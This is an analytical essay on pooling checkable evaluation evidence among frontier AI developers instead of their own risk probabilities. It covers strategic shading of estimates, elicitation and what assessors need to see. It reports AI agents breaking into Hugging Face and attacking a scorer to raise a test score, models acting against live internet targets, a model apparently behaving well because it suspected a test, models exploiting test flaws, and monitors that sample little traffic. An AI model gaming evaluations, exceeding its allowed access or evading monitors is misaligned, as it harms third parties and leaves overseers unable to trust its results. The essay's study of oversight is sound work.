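# Pooling checkable evaluation evidence instead of AI developers' own risk probabilities

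## What would AI developers be pooling, and why?

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each judges largely by itself whether its next step is safe enough to take, whether that is releasing a new model or letting models carry out AI research with little human supervision. A badly wrong judgment could harm everyone, and some of the harm might be impossible to undo. Pooling means that these competitors share what they know about such a step before any of them takes it. They could share their conclusions, such as "we put the risk at 1%", or the evidence behind them: test results, records of how the testing went, and access to the model so that others can test it again.

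The idea became more pressing in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

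### Tests, effort and the final number

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes only models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. It counts companies that significantly extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A common example is the "capture the flag" exercise, which measures hacking ability. The tester sets up a small computer network with a security hole, hides a short string of text (the flag) on one of the machines, and tells the model to find it. The model types commands, reads the output and tries something else. If it returns the right string, it has broken in. The tester runs many of these challenges and reports the share that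 the model solved. A transcript is the full record of one run, including every command and reply.

The share of challenges a model solves depends heavily on elicitation, the tester's effort to get the model to show its full ability through better prompts, extra tools, further training or repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a challenge on one attempt in ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will probably record a failure, while one who allows twenty independent attempts will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Both testers report honestly on the same model. A reader therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the tester put little effort into elicitation.

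Reviewers can also question what a test measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of reviewers asking whether capture-the-flag exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. It also notes that outsiders who rerun a test often find that small changes in the prompt shift the result, or that the scoring method has a previously unnoticed bias.

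To get from scores like these to a view about catastrophe, someone has to guess who would misuse the ability, whether the safeguards would hold, and how bad the damage would be. The result is a bottom-line risk probability, meaning a developer's single overall estimate or rating of the chance that a model or an action causes catastrophe. Many such judgments are expressed in words rather than numbers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how carefully the builders train, test and restrain their models. A developer that estimates the risk of its own next step is therefore partly judging its own conduct.

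### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why it is not enough for each developer to make a careful estimate and act on it, even when all of them are honest and want only the common good. When several parties can each take a step alone, the step happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile. Whether it happens therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is also the one most likely to be too optimistic.

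In their model, let V be the true value of the step, negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N parties estimates V with its own random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that a single party mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one party acts by mistake is then about one half with four parties and 58% with five, even though none of them is biased. Adding parties makes the average estimate more accurate, but it also pushes the highest estimate further above the true value.

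The same problem arises with risk estimates. Suppose five developers could each take a certain step, and they honestly estimate the chance that it ends in catastrophe at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8%. Each would go ahead only if it believed the risk was below 4%. If they act alone, the developer at 2% goes ahead and exposes the other four to the risk. If all five have committed to act on the average, which is 5%, nobody goes ahead. A majority vote would also stop the step, four to one. So would a rule of unanimous consent, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one party can block an initiative, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and good steps are blocked too often.

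A developer could also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a wider margin before it acts. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, a party with one peer should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 above zero, and a party with three peers only if it is at least 1. This works if every party knows roughly how many others there are and trusts them to apply the same discipline, conditions that are hard for commercial rivals to meet.

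Nothing in the five-developer example shows that the developer at 2% is wrong. It may have run a test that the other four never thought of, but the average gives its estimate the same weight as theirs. Averaging can also make a step look safer than it is. Suppose two developers have each found a different way the step could go wrong, each with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and neither knows of the other's finding. Both honestly report 3% without sharing the finding behind it. The average is 3%, so under the 4% rule both go ahead. If they had exchanged findings, each would have seen two independent routes to catastrophe and a combined risk of 1 − 0.97², or just under 6%.

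Developers also compete, so honest error is only part of the problem. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement, signed by Amodei and others, according to which every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. Sharing information does not remove that pressure. A developer might accept that the risk is 5% and go ahead anyway for fear that a rival will. The companies therefore need an agreement as well. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, asked how developers could stop together once one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. Such an agreement only works if every party believes the trigger has been met, so the parties still need evidence they can show each other.

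*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a serious objection to this whole line of thought. It builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues answer that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse offset a stronger bias against acting. That answer seems fairly good for frontier AI, because competition pushes developers towards acting and so leaves no obvious surplus of caution to offset. A long run of successful gambles is also little comfort if one failure cannot be reversed. The objection has more force for steps that a developer could undo.

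### Layers of sharing

A developer can hand over anything from a single number to the model itself. The table follows an imaginary case in which a developer has tested a model on 40 capture-the-flag challenges.

| Layer | What the recipient gets | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability | "We put the risk at 2%" | Believe it or not |
| Written argument | The reasoning that leads from the tests to 2% | Look for weak inferences and hidden assumptions |
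| Summary scores | "The model solved 12 of 40 challenges" | Compare the score with other models' scores, if the tests match |
| Raw results and elicitation record | The transcripts, with the prompts, tools and number of attempts | Recount the successes and judge how hard the tester tried |
| Access to the model | Use of the model under agreed conditions | Repeat the tests, or run different ones |

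A recipient with only one of these layers can miss a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a reviewer who studies only the design of a test cannot catch mistakes that emerge when someone runs it. But rerunning a test takes time and computing power, models do not give the same answer every time, and an exact repeat may require techniques that the developer wants to keep secret.

The more important division is between soft judgments and hard evidence. A soft judgment is an opinion, such as "We put the risk at 2%", that no outsider can show to be false by inspecting records. The absence of a catastrophe would fit an honest estimate of 10% about as well as an honest estimate of 2%. Hard evidence consists of records or access that an outsider can inspect, rerun or test. If a developer says that its model solved 12 of 40 challenges and hands over the transcripts, anyone competent can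 check the count. Without the transcripts, the recipient has to take the claim on trust.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) contains both kinds of statement. It describes how the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program scoring them. An investigator with the logs can confirm or refute that. Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. He gives his reasons and may well be right, but no log could show whether he had overstated or understated what he believes.

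That gap lets a developer shade its report, which means moving it in a favourable direction without stating a provable falsehood. For example, a developer might privately lean towards 5% but write 3%. If the group acts on an average of the reports, one shaded report shifts the number for everybody.

Hard evidence lets recipients form their own estimates from the same material, but it does not make them agree. Bostrom and colleagues list sharing data and reasoning as a first line of defence against the unilateralist's curse, but they expect disagreement to persist often, even among people who have all the facts.

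Developers may also have little checkable evidence to pool. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' present claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She thinks the most urgent need is to produce far more concrete evidence, ahead of checking the existing claims.

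### Rivals, assessors, governments and the public

Rival developers are the obvious recipients, since they face the same decision and know how to read a transcript, but they are also the people a company most wants to keep its methods from. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) shows that the leading companies do talk to each other. But Cotra says that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, socially and legally, and that developers mainly learn about each other's work from what they publish.

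Developers can avoid some of this by using a common assessor, an outside party that receives the evidence and forms its own view of the risk, so that rivals don't have to see each other's files. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This is still a soft judgment, but METR has no model of its own to sell. The three largest American developers may soon have another such body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI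 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch a joint standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight.

Governments already receive some evidence. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates the reviews, which cover cybersecurity, misuse and other threats to national security.

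Cotra disagrees with Brundage and colleagues about how much of the evidence should be public. She wants assessors to publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe without sharing much of the profit from moving fast, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently, and they could tell rigorous assessors from friendly ones. She says of METR's published investigation of the Hugging Face incident that, for a careful reader, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine", although METR withheld its prompts and code. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on deep private access. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The two positions are partly compatible, since an assessor can see everything and publish most of it.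 They conflict over material that would let outsiders check the result but would also help a competitor or an attacker.

Whether developers should exchange evidence instead of probabilities depends partly on how much hard evidence reduces the opportunity for misreporting, given that the developer still chooses which tests to run and which records to hand over. It also depends on how much letting others inspect the evidence would compromise the company's secrets and security.

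## Why is a bottom-line risk probability easy to shade?

In the earlier example, the five developers' honest estimates of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8% averaged 5%, above the 4% limit, so they stopped. If the developer who estimated 8% reports 2% instead, the average falls to 3.8% and the step goes ahead.

A company that privately believes the risk is 8% might report 2% because it fears a rival outside the agreement, or because it expects to keep most of the profit while everyone shares the damage. Either way, it is unlikely to be caught, because its 2% is an opinion and another member of the group reported the same number in good faith.

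The group could protect itself a little by using the median, the middle report, instead of the average. With one false report, the numbers are 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6%, so the median is 4% and the step still fails the test. But if the developer at 6% also reports 2%, the median drops to 2%. Mild shading by everyone also works. If all five developers take a quarter off their honest estimates, the average and the median both fall to 3.75%, and no single report looks odd.

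Companies can also shade their estimates upwards, since one that has fallen behind gains from a pause. If all five think another step carries a 3% risk, any one of them can block it by reporting 9%, which raises the average to 4.2%.

### Shading in a chain of judgments

A developer usually reaches a number like 2% by breaking the catastrophe into stages, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. For example, a developer deciding whether to let a model carry out AI research with little supervision might make the five judgments in the table below, each assuming that everything above it has come true.

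| Judgment | Honest value | Lowered by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| The model is able to hide what it is doing | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| It attempts something seriously harmful | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Monitoring misses the attempt | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Staff fail to contain the consequences | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| The damage is catastrophic | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| **All five together** | **0.6%** | **about 0.14%** |

Together, the entries in the right-hand column lower the risk estimate by more than three quarters, yet it is hard to call any of them false. If the developer stages 20 harmful attempts to see how many its monitors miss, it should expect about six misses at the honest rate and four or five at the lowered one, so five misses would be consistent with both rates. Records can narrow the plausible range much more for some of these factors than for others, and nobody can test the last one by experiment.

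Honest mistakes of the same size distort the result much less. If a developer is off by about a quarter on each of the five factors, but too high on some and too low on others, the errors partly cancel and the product typically changes by less than a factor of two. If all five estimates are about a quarter too low, the product shrinks by a factor of more than four. This can happen without anyone intending it, because five teams can each pick the low end of a range they consider defensible, and the person who multiplies their estimates may never learn that they all did so.

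The developer also decides how to build the chain. It could add a sixth judgment, say a 0.7 chance that no outside organisation steps in, and bring 0.6% down to 0.42%, even if the fourth factor already covered most of that possibility. It could leave out a whole route to catastrophe. Or it could measure how often monitoring fails with ordinary models and use that figure for a model that is good at hiding. If the failure rate with such a model is really 0.6, the final estimate should be twice as high, at 1.2%. Readers cannot detect any of these choices from the final percentage alone. If they see the whole chain, they can dispute the choices, but they will seldom be able to show that the developer did not believe what it wrote.

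### Track records and scoring rules

People usually decide whose probabilities to trust by comparing past forecasts with what happened. For example, when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30% of those days. This comparison requires many forecasts, and far more when the events are rare.

Suppose the true risk of catastrophe per step is 3% and a developer always reports 1%. Each catastrophe favours the true figure by 3 to 1, while each uneventful step favours the reported figure by only 0.99 to 0.97. Logarithms let us add the evidence across steps, and on average the true figure gains 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99), or about 0.013, per step. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3, so it takes about 230 independent steps, with around seven catastrophes among them, for the outcomes to favour the true figure that strongly. At one step a month,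 that is 19 years. An irreversible catastrophe would end the series the first time it happened, so such a record could never be collected.

Until a catastrophe happens, the record slightly favours the shaded figure over the true one. If the true risk is 3% per step, twenty steps in a row will pass without a catastrophe 54% of the time. An observer who then compares 3% with a shaded figure of 1% will find that the evidence favours 1% by about 1.5 to 1.

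One could score developers on their forecasts of more frequent events, such as the number of security incidents in the next quarter. This would expose a company that forecasts badly, but it would do less to catch one that shades on purpose, because that company can forecast the frequent events honestly and shade only the probability that decides whether it may proceed.

A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores forecasters so that their expected score is best when they report exactly what they believe. Under the Brier score, the best-known example, a forecaster who reports a probability r receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p.

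That solution works when the forecaster cares only about the score, but a developer also cares about going ahead. If it believes the risk is 8% and reports 2%, the expected extra penalty is 0.06², or 0.0036. With a maximum fine of $1 billion, shading would cost it $3.6 million on average. If going ahead is worth $100 million to the company, the maximum fine would have to be about $28 billion before shading cost more than it gained.

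Even a fine that large might not work, because after a real catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect it. If the developer pays only when nothing goes wrong, its expected penalty is (1 − p)r², and its best report is zero whatever it believes. And when a high estimate persuades the group not to take the step, nobody finds out whether the estimate was right.

Scoring rules work better for questions that resolve soon and whose outcomes can't hurt anyone. A developer could forecast what share of hacking challenges an outside team will get its model to solve, and the group could score the forecast a month later. This would require the developer to let the outside team use the model.

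### Cheap talk

Without penalties or proof, a risk estimate is what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify. The standard analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which examines how much an informed party can tell a decision-maker when their interests differ somewhat and both know it.

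In the usual textbook version, applied here to a developer and its group, the danger d is equally likely beforehand to be any value between 0 and 1. Only the developer sees d. The group hears the developer's message and then chooses a level of caution c. The group wants c to match d, so its loss is (c − d)². The developer wants slightly less caution than the danger warrants, so its loss is (c − d + b)², where the bias b is the difference between the levels of caution the two sides want.

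The group can't take a precise report at face value. If it did, a developer with a bias of b = 0.05 would report a number 0.05 below the truth. The group would expect this and add 0.05 back, so the developer would subtract 0.10, and so on. Only a small set of coarse messages can remain informative. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in this version of the model, n distinguishable messages are possible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the developer can use at most three. For two messages, the expression reaches 1 at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, the group learns nothing from the developer and does best to rely on what it already believed.

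With a bias of 0.05, the three messages divide the scale unequally. "High" covers dangers above 0.87, "medium" covers 0.53 to 0.87, and "low" covers 0 to 0.53. The group responds with caution at the middle of each range, which is 0.93, 0.70 and 0.27. A developer that sees a danger of 0.90 would like caution of 0.85. It truthfully says "high" because the resulting caution of 0.93 is closer to 0.85 than the 0.70 it would get by saying "medium". The categories have to be wide for this to work. They have to be widest at the low end, because the developer is tempted to understate the danger, and this makes "low" the least informative message.

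No one knows what b is for a real company, and having to guess it makes the group's situation a different game from the one in the model. Developers also care about their reputations, and their employees can leak. Both make outright lying riskier than it is in the model, so real estimates may carry more information. On the other hand, three messages is the maximum. The model always has another outcome in which the group ignores everything the developer says, so the developer has no reason to say anything useful. Asking several developers helps most when their interests bias them in opposite directions. If they all want to proceed, their reports are biased in the same direction.

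### Anthropic's August 2026 ratings

Anthropic publishes its risk estimates in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misaligned models acting on aims their developer did not intend, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic says it chose the higher risk label because it had become less sure of its case for the lower one. As quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it cites "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but adds that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

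According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the main cause of the incidents was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July with several models. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published its rating.

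The rating rests on a chain of judgments much like the five-factor example. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about and the kinds it might have missed. It divides the unknown kinds into pervasive misalignment, which would show up across many situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only under particular conditions. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop, all of which Anthropic grades in words.

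| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

To cover what the table leaves out, Anthropic also argues that its list of routes to catastrophe is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Much of the assessment depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to work against oversight without leaving signs of it. If that claim is wrong, several of the other judgments fail too, so overconfidence about it would make the whole assessment overconfident.

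Words leave even more room for shading than numbers do. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would stop 75% of the harm. Multiplying the chance of the misalignment by the share of harm that gets through gives 0.25%. Another reader, who takes the same words to mean 5% and 55%, gets 2.25%, which is nine times as much. Both readings fit the words, though Anthropic gave neither pair of numbers.

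Informed readers dispute the individual grades. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to stop pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered, because a company that hasn't detected the misalignment has probably not guarded against it. He also points out that one component of the total, deliberately engineered misalignment, is already rated "low", so the total could hardly have been "very low". Both objections seem sound to me, but neither shows that Anthropic misreported what it believes.

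Anthropic's earlier labels also covered a wide range of risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, after seeing models take misaligned actions to get through difficult tasks, Anthropic rated the risk from its new Mythos Preview model as higher than for earlier models but still "very low". Crawford and Sobel's model predicts such broad labels at the reassuring end of a scale, although honest caution about false precision would produce them too.

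Anthropic's August rating shows how much freedom a developer has in choosing a risk label. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review the draft against internal documents. According to that review, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If the opponents had won, Anthropic could have published "very low" on the same eight claims, and no outsider could have proved the label false. This is not evidence that Anthropic shaded the rating, since raising it made the company look worse and Anthropic said openly that its arguments did not require the change.

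Anthropic has acknowledged the difficulty in a related area, judging whether a model has crossed a threshold for being able to automate AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, that confidently ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the risk reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

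Claims about safeguards raise the same problem. After Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, it said the safeguards on its released models would have prevented them. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. In the five-factor example, a claim like this would lower the third or fourth factor.

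The same risk report also contains statements that can be checked. Anthropic discloses, for instance, that one of its monitors samples only 0.2% of one class of internal traffic, and the blog ai.rud.is notes that the cybersecurity incidents behind the new rating all occurred in that traffic. Someone with access to the monitoring system could check the 0.2% figure in an afternoon. The blog's author considers the risk labels the least interesting part of the report and values the incident write-ups most, because they contain specific claims that could turn out to be false.

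### The case for keeping developers' estimates

The estimates are still worth keeping, because the people who built a model have watched it for months. They remember which results surprised them, which experiments they abandoned and which explanations they never quite believed, and little of this is recorded in a form they could share. For example, an outsider who read every transcript would not learn that Anthropic's senior staff had split over the August rating. A developer would pass on more of this knowledge by publishing the spread of its staff's estimates, not just one label.

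But insiders also miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found the three break-ins. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material to share with METR.

Raw evidence also needs interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential material about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. They could also interpret the same situation differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"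 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A developer's own estimate gives the assessor something to compare with. If the developer arrives at 1% and the assessor at 5% from the same files, they can compare their estimates factor by factor to find where they differ. Without having to give an estimate, a developer could hand over a million transcripts and not say which risks worry it.

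An estimate stated beforehand can also expose a developer's overconfidence later, which is a reason to insist on one. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It then found that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had used those platforms, in some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but in August it retroactively raised the February rating to "low". Because the original rating was on record, everyone could see that the company had been too confident.

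Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened and make the correction only because it still had the transcripts. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging of suspicious messages, so Anthropic had no list of warnings to consult. Instead, it ran another model over every message the contractors had sent, and its staff read the 62 flagged conversations that neither its own teams nor deliberate safety testing could explain.

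## What must be handed over before others can check the estimate?

Suppose the developer whose model solved 12 of 40 capture-the-flag challenges offers that score as evidence that the model is a poor hacker. The score could be accurate but misleading if the developer ran the test four times and reported only the lowest result, cut the model off too early, or tested a version that lacked the last month of training. To rule these things out, an assessor needs the transcript of every task, a list of all the runs, proof of the model version, the record of real incidents and a full account of the elicitation. The assessor also needs to use the model, because some ways of skewing the result don't show up in any record.

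### Transcripts and results for each task

A score of 12 out of 40 doesn't show why the model failed the other 28 challenges. It may have refused to attack, run out of time, or been given a broken challenge with a missing file. These failures aren't evidence that the model is bad at hacking, and an assessor who has the transcripts can exclude them. A developer that doesn't share the transcripts can count them all as failures and report a lower score, which makes the model look less capable.

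Scores can also come out too high. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers, describes how METR estimated the "time horizon" of the model GPT-5.4. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A company might prefer to quote 13 hours when selling the model and 6 when defending its safety, and nobody can judge between the two figures without reading a record of what the model did.

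If the transcripts include the model's reasoning, they can also make a reassuring result less convincing. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a motive to underperform by letting it learn that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but according to OpenAI, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of these samples that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples. The model may therefore have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

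An assessor has to see the questions as well as the answers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a virology test in a format with one right answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder format in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling, which hid the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not slanting its result, but a developer that wanted to hide progress could choose an easy format on purpose.

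### All the runs, including the ones left out

The one-in-ten model from the earlier example solves the challenge at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time, so its developer can truthfully report 10% or 65%. The 10% figure matters if a single failure would expose the attacker, and the 65% figure if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. OpenAI suggests that testers also report the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $20, a success costs about $200, because it takes ten attempts on average.

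The jump from 10% to 65% depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose two models each solve an average of 4 out of 40 challenges per run. A model with a 10% chance at every challenge will have solved about 26 of them at least once after ten runs, while a model that always solves the same four will still have solved only those. An assessor can't tell them apart from their average scores, and needs the results for each task over several runs.

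Reports that a model never succeeded need similar care. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the trials fail to rule out at 95% confidence. That rate is 9.5% for 30 trials and 1% for 300. So a developer that reports "no successes in 30 trials" hasn't ruled out a model that would succeed at least once in most sets of ten attempts. Even after 300 trials without a success, the true rate could be 1%, which would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

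Ordinary scores have the same uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, calculates that a model with 83 right answers out of 100 could score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a model with 87 isn't clearly better. ISED asks evaluators to publish such ranges in almost all cases.

These calculations assume that the developer has reported every run. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the developer runs five batches of 30 trials. A single batch has no successes 21% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the five has none is about 70%. The developer can then hand over only that batch, with all 30 genuine transcripts. The full set of 150 trials would contain seven or eight successes on average.

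An assessor can't detect this by reading the transcripts more carefully, because the evidence is in the transcripts they never received. A log that records each run automatically when it starts would help, as would an agreement before testing on how many runs there will be. An assessor could also compare the transcripts with the developer's records of computing use. If the records show five times as much computing as the transcripts account for, the developer would need to explain the difference.

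### The model version and the record of incidents

Developers often test several versions of a model before release, and the versions can differ a lot. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute two successive versions of Mythos Preview. The later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising long attacks. A report on the earlier version would have used the same model name but understated the later version's ability.

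A developer can also test the right model with its safeguards on and mistake its refusals for inability. The assessor therefore needs to know which safeguards were active in each test. Ideally the developer tests the model with and without them, since an attacker may find a way around them. To show that the tested and released versions are the same, the developer could take a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file at the time of the test and again at release. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The assessor would still have to confirm that the file with that fingerprint was the one running.

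Records of real incidents help with the parts of a risk estimate that tests cover least well, such as how often a model attempts something harmful when nobody has staged the situation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks for an analysis of the developer's internal incidents and of whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. The second analysis matters because a developer that finds a model misbehaving will train the behaviour away, and the incident log will then look clean whether the training removed the cause or only the visible signs. An assessor therefore needs to know what the developer corrected and how.

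An incident count also means little unless others know how much activity it covers. One Anthropic monitor, for example, samples 0.2% of one class of internal traffic. If 100 separate incidents occurred in that traffic and the sampling were random, the monitor would have an 82% chance of missing them all. A report of "no incidents detected" would be true, but it would be very little evidence that none had occurred.

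### How much elicitation changes a score

The UK AI Security Institute has produced some of the best measurements of this. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more computing than published tests usually allow. They measured computing in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they told the models whether each answer was right.

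| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
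| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, the table shows effects that differ enough between tests to make any general correction for low effort hard to apply. More than 600 times the usual budget changed almost nothing on HealthBench, while a larger budget added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions raised scores on every test, by 6 to 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not told. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so a test that withholds this feedback may understate the danger.

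The results are more worrying for capture-the-flag challenges. McFadyen and colleagues drew on earlier runs of ten models on 71 such challenges, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. OpenAI notes that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on one of the institute's cyber ranges by up to 59%, again with no sign of levelling off. If the developer in the example stopped its model at 5 million tokens, the result of 12 out of 40 is a minimum, and the record has to include the token limit so that readers can tell.

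Newer models also tend to make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A developer that tests every model in exactly the same way can therefore underestimate each new model's abilities by more than the last.

The software around a model also affects its score. A "scaffold" (OpenAI says "harness") is the program that gives the model its tools, feeds results back to it and controls when it tries again. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on a set of general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

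The 28-point figure should be treated with some caution because one scaffold had different tools from the other two. It also excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap for Opus shrank to 14 points. A seemingly clerical decision therefore halved the effect, which is another reason to ask for the transcripts.

Differences of this size can exceed the progress from one model to the next. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, cites earlier work by METR that found this on some tasks where models act as agents.

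### Why elicitation is the hardest item to check

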